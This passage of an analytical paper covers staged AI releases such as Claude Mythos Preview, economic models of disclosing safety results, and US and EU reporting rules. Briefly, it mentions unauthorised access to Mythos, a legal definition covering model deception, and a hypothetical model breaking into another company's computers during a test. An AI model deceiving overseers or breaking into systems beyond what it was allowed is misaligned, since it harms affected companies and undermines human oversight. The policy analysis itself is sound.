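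Leaks would shorten the window. If attackers had a 3% chance of obtaining the model each week, a planned window of 24 weeks would protect defenders for only about 17 weeks on average. NOOPS (2026), a newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users reached Mythos through access linked to a contractor. Adding partners helps more defenders but also creates more ways for the model to leak.

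The game also leaves out rival developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model, the window ends for everyone, however carefully the first developer guards its own model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. A 24-week window would just fit within 6 months if no other company released early to win customers.

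### Liability and attackers in a hurry

Landolt and colleagues assume that defenders make full use of their head start. In a 2026 model of staged access, Gans examines what would make them do so. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs those it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A defensive window gives the bank time, and liability for harm determines how hard the bank works during that time.

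Stronger liability makes the bank search more for flaws, but the attacker expects this and hurries to exploit them before they are gone. Suppose stronger liability leads the bank to spend another 6 on defence, which would reduce expected harm by 10 if the attacker did not react. If the attacker hurries and expected harm falls by only 5, society loses 1. Partial liability can therefore be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start.

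A longer window weakens this objection, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker is still excluded. With a long enough window, full liability is best. But a long window also keeps the AI model from everyone else, and if that does enough harm, a shorter window with partial liability is better. Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is the right choice in more situations, though the best window is not necessarily longer. These results apply when the software has few flaws to begin with, which may not be true of old systems.

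A regulator should therefore set the window and the liability together. But liability can help only if the defender can respond to it. Much of the world's software depends on volunteers, who may want to fix a flaw but lack the time.

### Three releases in stages

Developers have staged releases for different reasons, and in different ways.

| AI model | First step | Next steps | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
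| GPT-2 | February 2019: OpenAI published the weights of a small version | Larger versions followed, and the full one came out in November | Fear of misuse, such as fake news |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026: about 50 partners | About 150 more organisations from June 2; a restricted public model of the same class on June 9 | Time for defenders to repair software |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026: about 20 partners | General release planned for "the coming weeks" | A request from the US government |

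OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2's weights once it had published them, so it staged the release by model size instead of by number of users, publishing larger versions over nine months. When it published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was useful information about the smaller versions, but a larger model may be able to do things that a smaller one cannot, so this method works best when harm grows gradually with size.

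Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The project's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It first wanted better safeguards, which it would test on a less risky model, and it promised a public report within 90 days.

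After 45 days, the initial update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled experiment, because the versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But the 271 repairs are direct evidence that a defender used its head start.

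Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, show where the process slowed down. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them, and the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical in severity.

| Stage reached by May 22 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, of any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

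By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that most of the usual 90 days remained and that it had probably missed some patches, but acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. This agrees with a result in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where the defender's welfare depends most on how fast it can write and test patches. A developer that wants a shorter window should therefore fund repairs as well as searches. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

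In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project a fantastic public relations move and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about the models, the window protected defenders less than it seemed, because attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, though Mozilla is only one partner. Schneier also objects that Anthropic did not release the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but it prevents outsiders from checking the totals. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a set of findings that included three false positives, a bug that was not a vulnerability and only one confirmed vulnerability. By contrast, 91% of the open-source flaws that were checked proved real, so the rate may vary a lot between projects.

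The choice of partners was also controversial. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of the newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such a supplier repairs its software, its customers are protected too. However, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, and had offered them to only about 200 organisations. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run.

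It is hard to say when the window closed. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public after nine weeks. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a patch shipped on the first day takes that long to reach every user. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused cybersecurity tasks, so attackers still lacked the relevant abilities as long as those safeguards held. In October Anthropic replaced the partner programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, so access now depends on who the user is.

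Anthropic's condition for widening access was vague. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5. The release is compatible with that statement, since blocking a whole subject is easier than telling good uses from bad ones, but outsiders had no published test result showing that the condition had been met.

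The government influenced both when **GPT-5.6** was released and who could use it first. Two White House offices asked for the limited release so that the government could test the model's security, according to Quartz (2026). The Information quotes Altman as telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but did not want it to become the long-term default. It objected, among other things, that the process keeps the best tools from defenders. That is a fair criticism of a testing stage, because 20 partners chosen for a security review may not be the organisations with the most to repair. Customers also learned from the phrase "the coming weeks" roughly when to expect the next step, but not what could stop it.

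### When each model is only a small advance

Most new AI models are only slightly better than those already available. A sceptic can argue that staging the release of such a model adds little, because the previous release has already served as its first stage. Making attackers wait for the new model barely hinders them, and the delay deprives everyone else of some of its benefit. If the developer also tests thoroughly, blocks misuse and monitors its users, it has even less to learn from a small first group.

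The running example supports part of this argument. Let *h* be the probability that the model is harmful. Releasing to everyone today is worth 100 − 250*h*, while starting with a first stage that always reveals harm is worth 91 − 106*h*. The first stage is therefore better only if *h* is above 6.25%. If it reveals harm only 60% of the time, this threshold rises to about 9.4%. If a small advance on a safe model has a 5% chance of being harmful, the developer should release it to everyone immediately.

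That answer changes if the developer counts the additional 300 of harm to other people assumed earlier. The limit for a stage that always reveals harm then falls from 6.25% to about 2.2%, so the stage is worthwhile for society even for the small advance. Small risks also add up over repeated releases. If ten releases each have an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 40%.

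A shorter stage costs less. If two weeks with a tenth of users revealed harm as reliably as a quarter-long stage, using it would be in the developer's own interest whenever *h* is above about 1.1%. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update within three days, so two weeks can be enough to find faults that ordinary users notice. Defenders would need longer to repair their software.

Landolt and colleagues' estimates also suggest that early access still helps when the new model is a smaller advance, but by less. In the case with one flaw, early access to o4-mini while attackers still had GPT-4o reduced attacks by 41% on average. For the much smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the reduction was 14%, and early access was not the best choice in a fifth of the draws.

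The sceptic's argument is weakest when a small improvement takes a model past an important threshold, such as completing an attack without human help. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. A developer may not learn that a threshold was near until the model has crossed it. It should therefore base the length of the first stage on tests of the specific abilities that worry it, rather than on the average improvement across benchmarks. If it plans to publish the weights, it can run the first stage as a hosted service, which it can still withdraw.

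## Deciding what safety information to publish, and when

After a quarter of testing, the developer in the running example has a result that its customers and regulators would like to see. It can publish the result before the release, with the release, after it or never. Most of the theory behind this choice comes from research on companies and their investors, and starts from the argument that no honest company should be able to gain by staying silent.

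### Why silence should look bad

Suppose a test gives each model a safety score from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe), all scores are equally likely, and outsiders value a model at the score they expect it to have. If nobody published, outsiders would assume 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing, so outsiders would infer that unpublished scores were below 50, and 25 on average. Developers with scores above 25 would then publish too, which would lower the average unpublished score to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

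*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples who may not lie about the number in a box but may be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, they assume it is empty. Even a monopolist that will never deal with the same customers again therefore does best to state the exact number.

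Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses what to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer or regulator assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman or firm does best to disclose everything.

This argument depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet. If it held for AI, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

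Outsiders must be able to check what the developer publishes. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A statement that testers found no dangerous abilities is closer to the promise, unless the developer describes the tests well enough for others to repeat them.

Unravelling also requires that publishing cause the developer no loss. A detailed safety report may help rivals or attackers, and Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* how such a loss stops the unravelling. A developer whose score is at the cutoff *T* is indifferent between publishing, which is worth *T* minus the loss, and being taken for an average silent developer, which is worth *T*/2 here. If the loss is 10, then *T* − 10 = *T*/2, so *T* = 20 and developers with scores below 20 don't publish.

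The developer also has to know what its audience wants. According to *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), silence can be the safer choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain. For example, a high score for finding software flaws may attract customers but alarm a regulator, so outsiders can't assume that a missing score is a bad one.

Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a salesman whose buyer can take in only a certain number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, scored as above, and its readers can take in five. The best five scores average about 86 and the other 15 about 38. A careful reader assumes that every unreported score is below the lowest reported one, but a reader who takes the five scores as typical will think the model much safer than it is. Publishing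 all 20 scores in a long system card doesn't help much if readers stop at the summary.

### When nobody knows whether a result exists

The condition that matters most for AI is that outsiders know the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. They can do so because investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, and a manager with no news can't prove that he has none.

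Let *r* be the probability that a developer has run the test. Developers publish scores above a cutoff *T* and hide the rest. A silent developer has either run no test, in which case its model is worth 50 on average, or hidden a score that averages *T*/2. Outsiders weight the two cases by how common they are:

value of silence = [(1 − *r*) × 50 + *r* × (*T*/100) × *T*/2] / [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *T*/100]

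A developer that scores exactly *T* must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so the value of silence is also *T*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = 100 × √(1 − *r*) / (1 + √(1 − *r*))

| Chance that a developer ran the test | Scores that stay unpublished | Share of all models with a hidden score | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Below 45.6 | 14% | 16% |
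| 60% | Below 38.7 | 23% | 37% |
| 75% | Below 33.3 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | Below 24.0 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9.1 | 9% | 90% |

Outsiders become more suspicious of developers who publish nothing as testing becomes more common, so developers with middling scores publish to avoid suspicion. A law that requires testing therefore reduces concealment even if it doesn't require publication. If 60% of developers test, they hide 39% of their results, and if 90% test, they hide 24%.

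The total number of hidden results falls much less, and rises until three quarters of developers run the test, because there are more results to hide. The hidden scores are also the lowest, which matter most for safety. A developer with a score of 5 stays silent in every row of the table. A testing requirement reveals the worst results only when nearly all developers comply and outsiders know it.

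The model assumes that managers care only about today's share price. Smith notes that managers publish bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers have similar reasons to publish bad news. Smith also observes that when a firm clearly has the information, the cost of disclosure better explains its silence. That probably applies to tests a developer has publicly promised to run.

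### Publishing before or after other people's news

Publishing is irreversible, so a developer with an unpublished result holds a real option over when to publish it. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* summarises a model that Acharya developed with Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer, published in 2011. In the model, investors don't know whether a firm has a result, and related public news is on the way. If a firm with a result publishes now, it gives up the chance that good news would raise its value further while it stayed silent. If it waits and the news is bad, it can still publish.

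Suppose a developer's result is worth 45 a month once published, while silence is worth 40 this month. Next month an independent test of similar models will raise the value of silence to 60 or lower it to 20, with equal probability. Publishing now is worth 90 over the two months. If the developer waits, it gets 40 this month. Next month it stays silent and gets 60 if the value of silence has risen, or publishes and gets 45 if it has fallen. Waiting is worth 92.5 on average, so the developer waits.

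If the independent test goes badly, every developer with a result worth more than 20 has a reason to publish it at once, whereas many can stay silent if the test goes well. This is why bad news, unlike good news, sets off clusters of disclosures. Acharya cites research showing that earnings warnings cluster within industries and come sooner when market conditions are poor. In the model, firms may also publish nothing for a time before the public news.

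This model was not built for AI, but it suggests that developers who publish a burst of reassuring safety results after an accident may have had them for months. The results may still be true, and readers can check the dates of the tests. The model also suggests that announcing in advance when a government institute will publish its evaluations may lead developers to hold back their own results until then. Requiring a safety report at launch prevents developers from waiting for outside news after the release before they publish, but they can still wait by postponing the release.

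### Why a later result can look better

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Not Only What But Also When*, prove that investors can respond more favourably to a result published late than to the same result published early. In their model, a manager may learn up to two results, each in the first or the second period, and can publish either, both or neither. The manager can't lie, but investors can't see when the manager learned a result. If the manager has published only one result by the end, the share price is at least as high when that result was published in the second period as when the same result was published in the first.

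The reason is what investors infer about the second score. Suppose 100 developers published a score of 70 in the first period and nothing since. Sixty have no second score, but their models would average 50 if tested. Twenty are hiding a second score of about 15, and 20 are hiding one of about 35 that they had from the start. Investors therefore expect a second score of 40 on average, so no developer with a 35 publishes it.

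Now suppose the developer first published the 70 in the second period. A developer that knew only the 35 in the first period would have published it then, because the cutoff was lower, so investors can rule out such developers. Without them, the average rises from 40 to about 41. Later publication also makes a very low hidden score more likely, but Guttman and colleagues show that the favourable effect is always at least as strong.

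This finding holds in equilibria where higher scores always raise the price and investors treat the two kinds of result alike. It disappears once the manager has published both. For AI, this suggests that publishing a safety score a month after release isn't in itself evidence of concealment. But many system cards include the test dates and the version tested, which gives outsiders information that the investors in the economic model lack. A late report also leaves users without a warning in the meantime, and the share price in the economic model doesn't include their losses.

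Guttman and colleagues also find that managers who care more about the current share price, such as those at firms about to issue shares or debt, publish more often in the first period. A developer preparing to sell shares to the public may therefore publish its favourable results sooner, before or with a release, without becoming more open in general.

### Tests that persuade a regulator to wait

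So far the developer has decided only whether to publish a result, but it also decides which tests to run. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a company that can choose how informative its tests are but can't hide what they find. A regulator decides when to take an irreversible step, such as recalling a drug. Without the company's tests, the regulator faces the problem McDonald and Siegel solved, except that it also doesn't know whether the drug is bad.

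A company that wants to keep its product on the market would ideally promise to reveal everything later, which would give the regulator a reason to wait. But once the regulator has waited, the company may prefer not to run the test. The promise is credible only if the company and the regulator largely agree on when the product should be recalled.

If the company and the regulator disagree strongly, the company does what Orlov and colleagues call pipetting, which means releasing information in small amounts. It runs no test until the regulator is about to act, then runs one just informative enough to prevent a recall most of the time.

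The running example shows how this could work for an AI model. Suppose a regulator suspends a released model when its probability of harm is above 40%, the level below which release is worthwhile on average. Bad news has raised the probability to 50%. The developer runs a test that every safe model passes and one third of harmful models fail. The model fails with probability 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6, in which case the regulator suspends it. If it passes, the probability of harm falls to (0.5 × 2/3)/(5/6) = 40%, which is just low enough for the regulator to wait.

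The developer keeps its model available in five cases out of six, although half of such models are harmful. The regulator gains nothing on average, because after a failed test it suspends the model, as it would have done without the test, and after a passed test it is indifferent between suspending the model and leaving it available. Every published result is true, so to detect this strategy a regulator has to ask how many harmful models the test would have missed.

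The conclusion reverses if the company wants the regulator to act quickly, for example to approve a launch. In one equilibrium, the company runs its tests and reveals everything immediately, because if it held something back, the regulator would expect to hear it soon and would wait. The company can end up worse off than if it had been unable to provide any information.

This suggests that the same developer could be open before a release and share less afterwards, though Orlov and colleagues do not apply their model to AI. Before a release that needs approval, the developer wants a quick decision, so it has a reason to provide full results. After the release, it wants the regulator to delay any suspension, so it has a reason to provide only a little at a time. Where no approval is needed, as in most AI releases so far, the developer lacks that reason to provide full results before release.

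A company can make its promise credible by handing the tests to an outside organisation. Orlov and colleagues predict that such tests will be more informative than in-house ones but will come later. An AI developer could sign a contract, before release, for an outside laboratory to test the model three months later and publish the result. It may not need the contract, though. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds, in a different theoretical model, that a party that never loses from delay can do equally well without committing in advance, as long as it provides more than a bare recommendation to keep waiting.

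### What a developer can report on launch day

A system card published on launch day can contain only what the developer knows by then. If the developer in the running example releases today, it can report an 80% chance that the model is safe. If it first spends a quarter on the imperfect test and the model passes, it can report 92%. If it uses the staged release, starting with a tenth of its users, and sees no harm for a quarter, it can report 91%. This last report includes evidence from real use, which a launch-day report on a new model can't, but the first tenth of users had to use the model without that report.

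When a safety report is due at launch, the developer can influence its content by choosing the launch date. A faster launch leaves less time for tests, so the report is shorter. The best rule is to require one report at launch and another after a fixed period of use, since a single deadline omits one kind of evidence.

Reports tied to launches also leave out models that are never launched. In the example, 22% of models fail the imperfect test, and the developer shelves them. Outsiders see only the cards of models that passed, so the developer's models look safer than they are on average. A government could require developers to publish failures too, but that could discourage testing. Waiting for the imperfect test is worth only 6.7 more than releasing today, so if publishing a failure reduced the developer's payoff by more than about 30, the developer would do better to release without testing.

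Developers have sometimes published their reports well after a launch. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and the first model card for it, a short version of a system card, is dated April 16, about three weeks later. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on February 2, 2025, and dated the system card February 25. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and dated its model card August 20, six weeks later.

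Three cases are too few to show how common such gaps are, and the dates alone don't explain them. A developer may have finished its tests but delayed writing the report, or it may have launched before finishing the tests. The second is much worse for users. Giving the date of each test in the report could show which happened.

The documents that developers do publish also leave a lot out. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose about their main models, gave them an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index's questions. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. A second report could add the evidence on use and effects.

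### What the rules require

By December 2026 the main rules in the United States and the European Union had made some of these choices for the largest developers.

| Rule | When | Who receives the information | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Before or at deployment | The public | A transparency report, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from large developers |
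| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Before or at deployment | The public | A similar report |
| EU code of practice | By the time the model enters the EU market, with a limited extension | The EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases | A report on systemic risks and safeguards |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release | The US government | Access to the model |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of these models must publish basic facts about them, such as their intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing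 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Under the law, developers can no longer launch a model first and report later. Experimental versions aren't exempt, so a three-week gap between launch and report, like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model were large enough. The law does exempt access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A partner programme such as Project Glasswing probably doesn't qualify, because its partners used the model to repair their own software.

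The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and in good faith. That helps to satisfy Grossman's condition that sellers can't lie. But it leaves several important choices to the developer:

- The developer chooses the launch date and writes the framework that determines which assessments it runs.
- A new report is due after a substantial modification, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. Small patches may therefore need no report.
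- It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

A large developer that uses a model only internally publishes no transparency report on it. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are useful for a government response, but the public can't obtain them through a records request, so they don't help customers interpret a delay.

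Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that materially increases such a risk. A break-in by a model into another company's computers during a test would often not count if nobody was hurt.

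New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original article. The size thresholds match California's, and a report is likewise due before or at deployment, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

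New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, or 24 hours in some cases, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state and submit quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Developers can decide when to launch and what to test about as freely as in California.

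An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance, which The Paypers describes as a difference from the other two states. Audits matter for Dye's problem because a developer will find it harder to pretend it has no result if an auditor checks whether it ran the tests it promised.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign. For the most capable models, signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks by the time they place it on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they act in good faith and provide an interim report. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

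The code largely prevents developers from withholding their results from the regulator, but gives them more freedom over what they publish. A signatory has to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Publishing less may keep useful details from attackers, but customers then have to trust the AI Office to notice a bad result and act on it.

**US government access.** A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that in practice the framework works like one. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing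 to release information about the framework.

A developer can formally decline to take part in the framework, but it then has to consider the government's other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic that June. If it takes part, it may have to finish its model up to 30 days earlier or release it up to 30 days later. In the running example, a 30-day delay reduces the value of an immediate release, 50, by about 1.7, which is a small loss unless a rival is close.

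Under the framework, the developer can decide what to tell the public, beyond what the states require. If outsiders know that the government has tested a model, they know that a result probably exists, and Dye's model implies that they should be more suspicious of silence. But the developer could blame the silence on the government, which may want to keep its findings secret. If the government published a list of the models it has tested, with dates but without results, outsiders would know when to question a developer's silence, and attackers would get very little help.

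## Testing the models against release records

Buhai derives five predictions from the patch and pivot model and states in advance what would refute each one. The tests would use only data that developers publish, such as evaluation results, model cards, release notes and incident reports. A "major release" means a pivot or anything marketed as a new generation.

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would refute it |
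|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes fewer and less varied results before a major release, then many at the release | Compare publications in the months around each release, allowing for differences between firms and calendar months | Publications stay level or rise beforehand |
| Performance settles at one level after patches and another after major releases | Look for two humps in the scores published afterwards | One hump, after someone has checked the labels |
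| Debt does not change when a firm makes patches that are easy to undo | Relate debt to patch timing among the firms with the most reversible technology | A clear effect of debt in that group |
| Patches bunch after a major release but not before it | Compare the intervals between patches on each side | The same bunching on both sides |
| Deeper silence before a release makes uptake jump more sharply at the buyers' cutoff | Compare uptake just below and just above the cutoff | The same jump after deep and shallow silences |

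Buhai did not collect the data, and nobody appears to have run the tests in the year since.

The closest any release-timing model has come to a test is a single case. Landolt and colleagues compared their game with Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview, and the two matched in giving defenders early access. But one match could be due to chance, and Anthropic's wider release came after nine weeks, sooner than the 12 or 24 weeks in the game.

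### How the measurements can mislead

Buhai puts different benchmarks on a common scale, then measures the variety of each month's results by their variance. A month with one publication gets a variance of zero, and a month with none is missing. Measured variety therefore falls when a developer publishes less, even if its results are just as spread out.

Suppose the true variance is always 1 and a developer publishes results at random times. The measured variance averages about 0.93 if the developer publishes four results a month on average, but only 0.42 if it publishes one. Buhai acknowledges that this fall is mechanical, so it can't count as separate evidence of silence. The proposed check uses the spread of publication dates within a month, which also shrinks mechanically when there are fewer results. A better test would compare only months with at least two results and draw the same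 number of results from each.

The predicted jump at release also comes partly from how Buhai counts publications. Any announcement of a new version counts, so a launch adds at least one. Release notes for patches count too, so if patches were rare before a launch and common after it, the total would dip and recover even if the developer published test results at a constant rate.

Monthly data are too coarse for developers that release major models weeks apart. A two-week silence from October 21 to November 3 would leave publications in both months and might not show up. The silences in the model can also be arbitrarily short, whereas Buhai measures the depth of a silence by averaging over the three months before a release.

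That measure also requires comparison months that aren't close to a release, and there may not be any. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how models perform without written reasoning. Every month from November to April was therefore within one month of a release, and even the narrowest window Buhai proposes covers two months on each side.

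The main regression has a related problem, because it compares every month with the month just before the release. Publication should be lowest in that month, so a real dip would appear as unusually high publication in all the others.

A developer may publish fewer test results before a launch because the people who publish them are busy preparing for it or are saving their results for it. Either would produce the predicted dip without any strategy for managing beliefs. In Buhai's model, outsiders know when the developer has stopped publishing, so anyone testing this prediction should first check whether the developer announced the pause. It would also help to look at publications that the launch team doesn't write, such as security notices for older products. If only the launch team publishes less, workload is the simpler explanation.

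Labelling an update as a patch or a pivot takes judgement, because outsiders often can't tell whether a new version number means a new base model or further training of the old one. If Opus 4.6 and 4.7 count as patches, the months above become a run of small updates after one major release. Buhai would sort updates with keywords and a simple classifier, then classify prominent doubtful cases by hand. The keywords include "next-gen", a term companies can use for any update. The people who classify the doubtful cases should not see the publication record, and the results should be reported under both labels.

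### What the other predictions can show

The prediction about patches follows from the model only with a further assumption. Suppose the firm patches when its technology *z* falls to 0 and pivots when it rises to 10. A patch resets *z* to 4 and a pivot resets it to 6, and between resets *z* moves at random with no drift. *z* therefore has to rise by 6 to get from the last patch to a pivot, and fall by 6 to get from the pivot to the next patch. These cases are symmetric, so patches are exactly as frequent before a pivot as after it. Buhai says this result would refute the prediction.

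Patches may well cluster after actual launches, because new products have more faults and more people looking for them. But that would be true of almost any software, so the pattern would be weak evidence for a real-options model. It is also hard to test when launches are close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so most of the period after the first launch was also the period before the second.

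Two humps in the distribution of performance are also weak evidence of two levels. A developer that makes both small and large updates could produce them, and so could a benchmark on which the best models cluster near the maximum score. One hump doesn't rule out two levels either, because two equally common groups with the same spread form two humps only if their averages differ by more than two standard deviations.

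The test on debt needs many more firms than the industry has. Buhai suggests examining the quarter of observations with the most reversible technology. With eight developers, those observations might come from just two. A test that small would probably find no effect of debt even if there were one. Finding no effect could support the prediction only if the test also ruled out effects large enough to matter.

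Testing uptake requires knowing the belief at which buyers adopt. Buhai would calculate this cutoff from the model's equation, which depends on buyers' payoffs and how fast beliefs drift, neither of which is public. Large launches also tend to involve longer preparation and more advertising, so deep silence and a sharp rise in uptake could occur together even if neither causes the other.

### Release dates

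Researchers disagree even about release dates. *Think Fast* dates GPT-4 Turbo to April 2024, while *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) dates it to November 2023. Both dates are defensible, because OpenAI announced a preview in November 2023 and made the finished version generally available in April 2024. The second study also dates GPT-5 to January 2026, although OpenAI released it in August 2025.

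Small differences in recorded release dates can change a study's results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, compares each model with better ones released within 90 days of it. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, puts the model just outside the window for one comparison. The median gap then falls from 12.63 to 8.54 points on a capability index.

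*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, hosted access, publication of the weights, and deployment by particular groups of users. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and offered hosted access the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. A test of irreversible release should use the date the weights were published, while a test of competition for customers should use the earlier date.

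Several collections of dates already exist, built for other purposes:

- GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It examines how often the companies delayed or withheld models in those regions and whether regulation was the reason. Comparing one model's dates in different places is useful because the model was equally finished everywhere.
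- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 frontier releases from five developers. Its dates come from mixed sources, including a research paper for one model and a cloud provider's model card for another.
- *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists 47 major releases, 23 of them open. It leaves out Moonshot, whose releases for English speakers it considered minor at the time.
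- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 33 developers and uses the date on which each model first appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.
- *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) tracks the dates on which eight developers improved their best benchmark scores. It drops benchmarks where repeated entries for minor variants would hide the rhythm of major releases.

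None of them records when a model was ready, so none can show how long its developer waited.

### How much bunching chance produces

In November 2025, four developers released major models within twelve days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, followed by xAI's Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. This cluster could reflect a race or chance, since random dates also form clusters.

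If releases are independent and come every *g* days on average, the number in the next twelve days follows a Poisson distribution with mean *x* = 12/*g*. The chance that at least three more follow a given release within twelve days is

1 − e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2)

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculated the average gap between flagship releases by the major developers. Putting those averages into the formula gives:

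| Year | Average gap in days | Chance that a release starts such a run | Expected runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 29 | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| 2025 | 14 | 5.6% | 1.5 |
| 2026, so far | 8 | 19% | 8.7 |

Runs can overlap, so the last column counts some long bursts more than once. With that overlap accounted for, chance alone would produce at least one run as tight as November's in about 60% of years at the 2025 pace. Such runs are routine at the 2026 pace.

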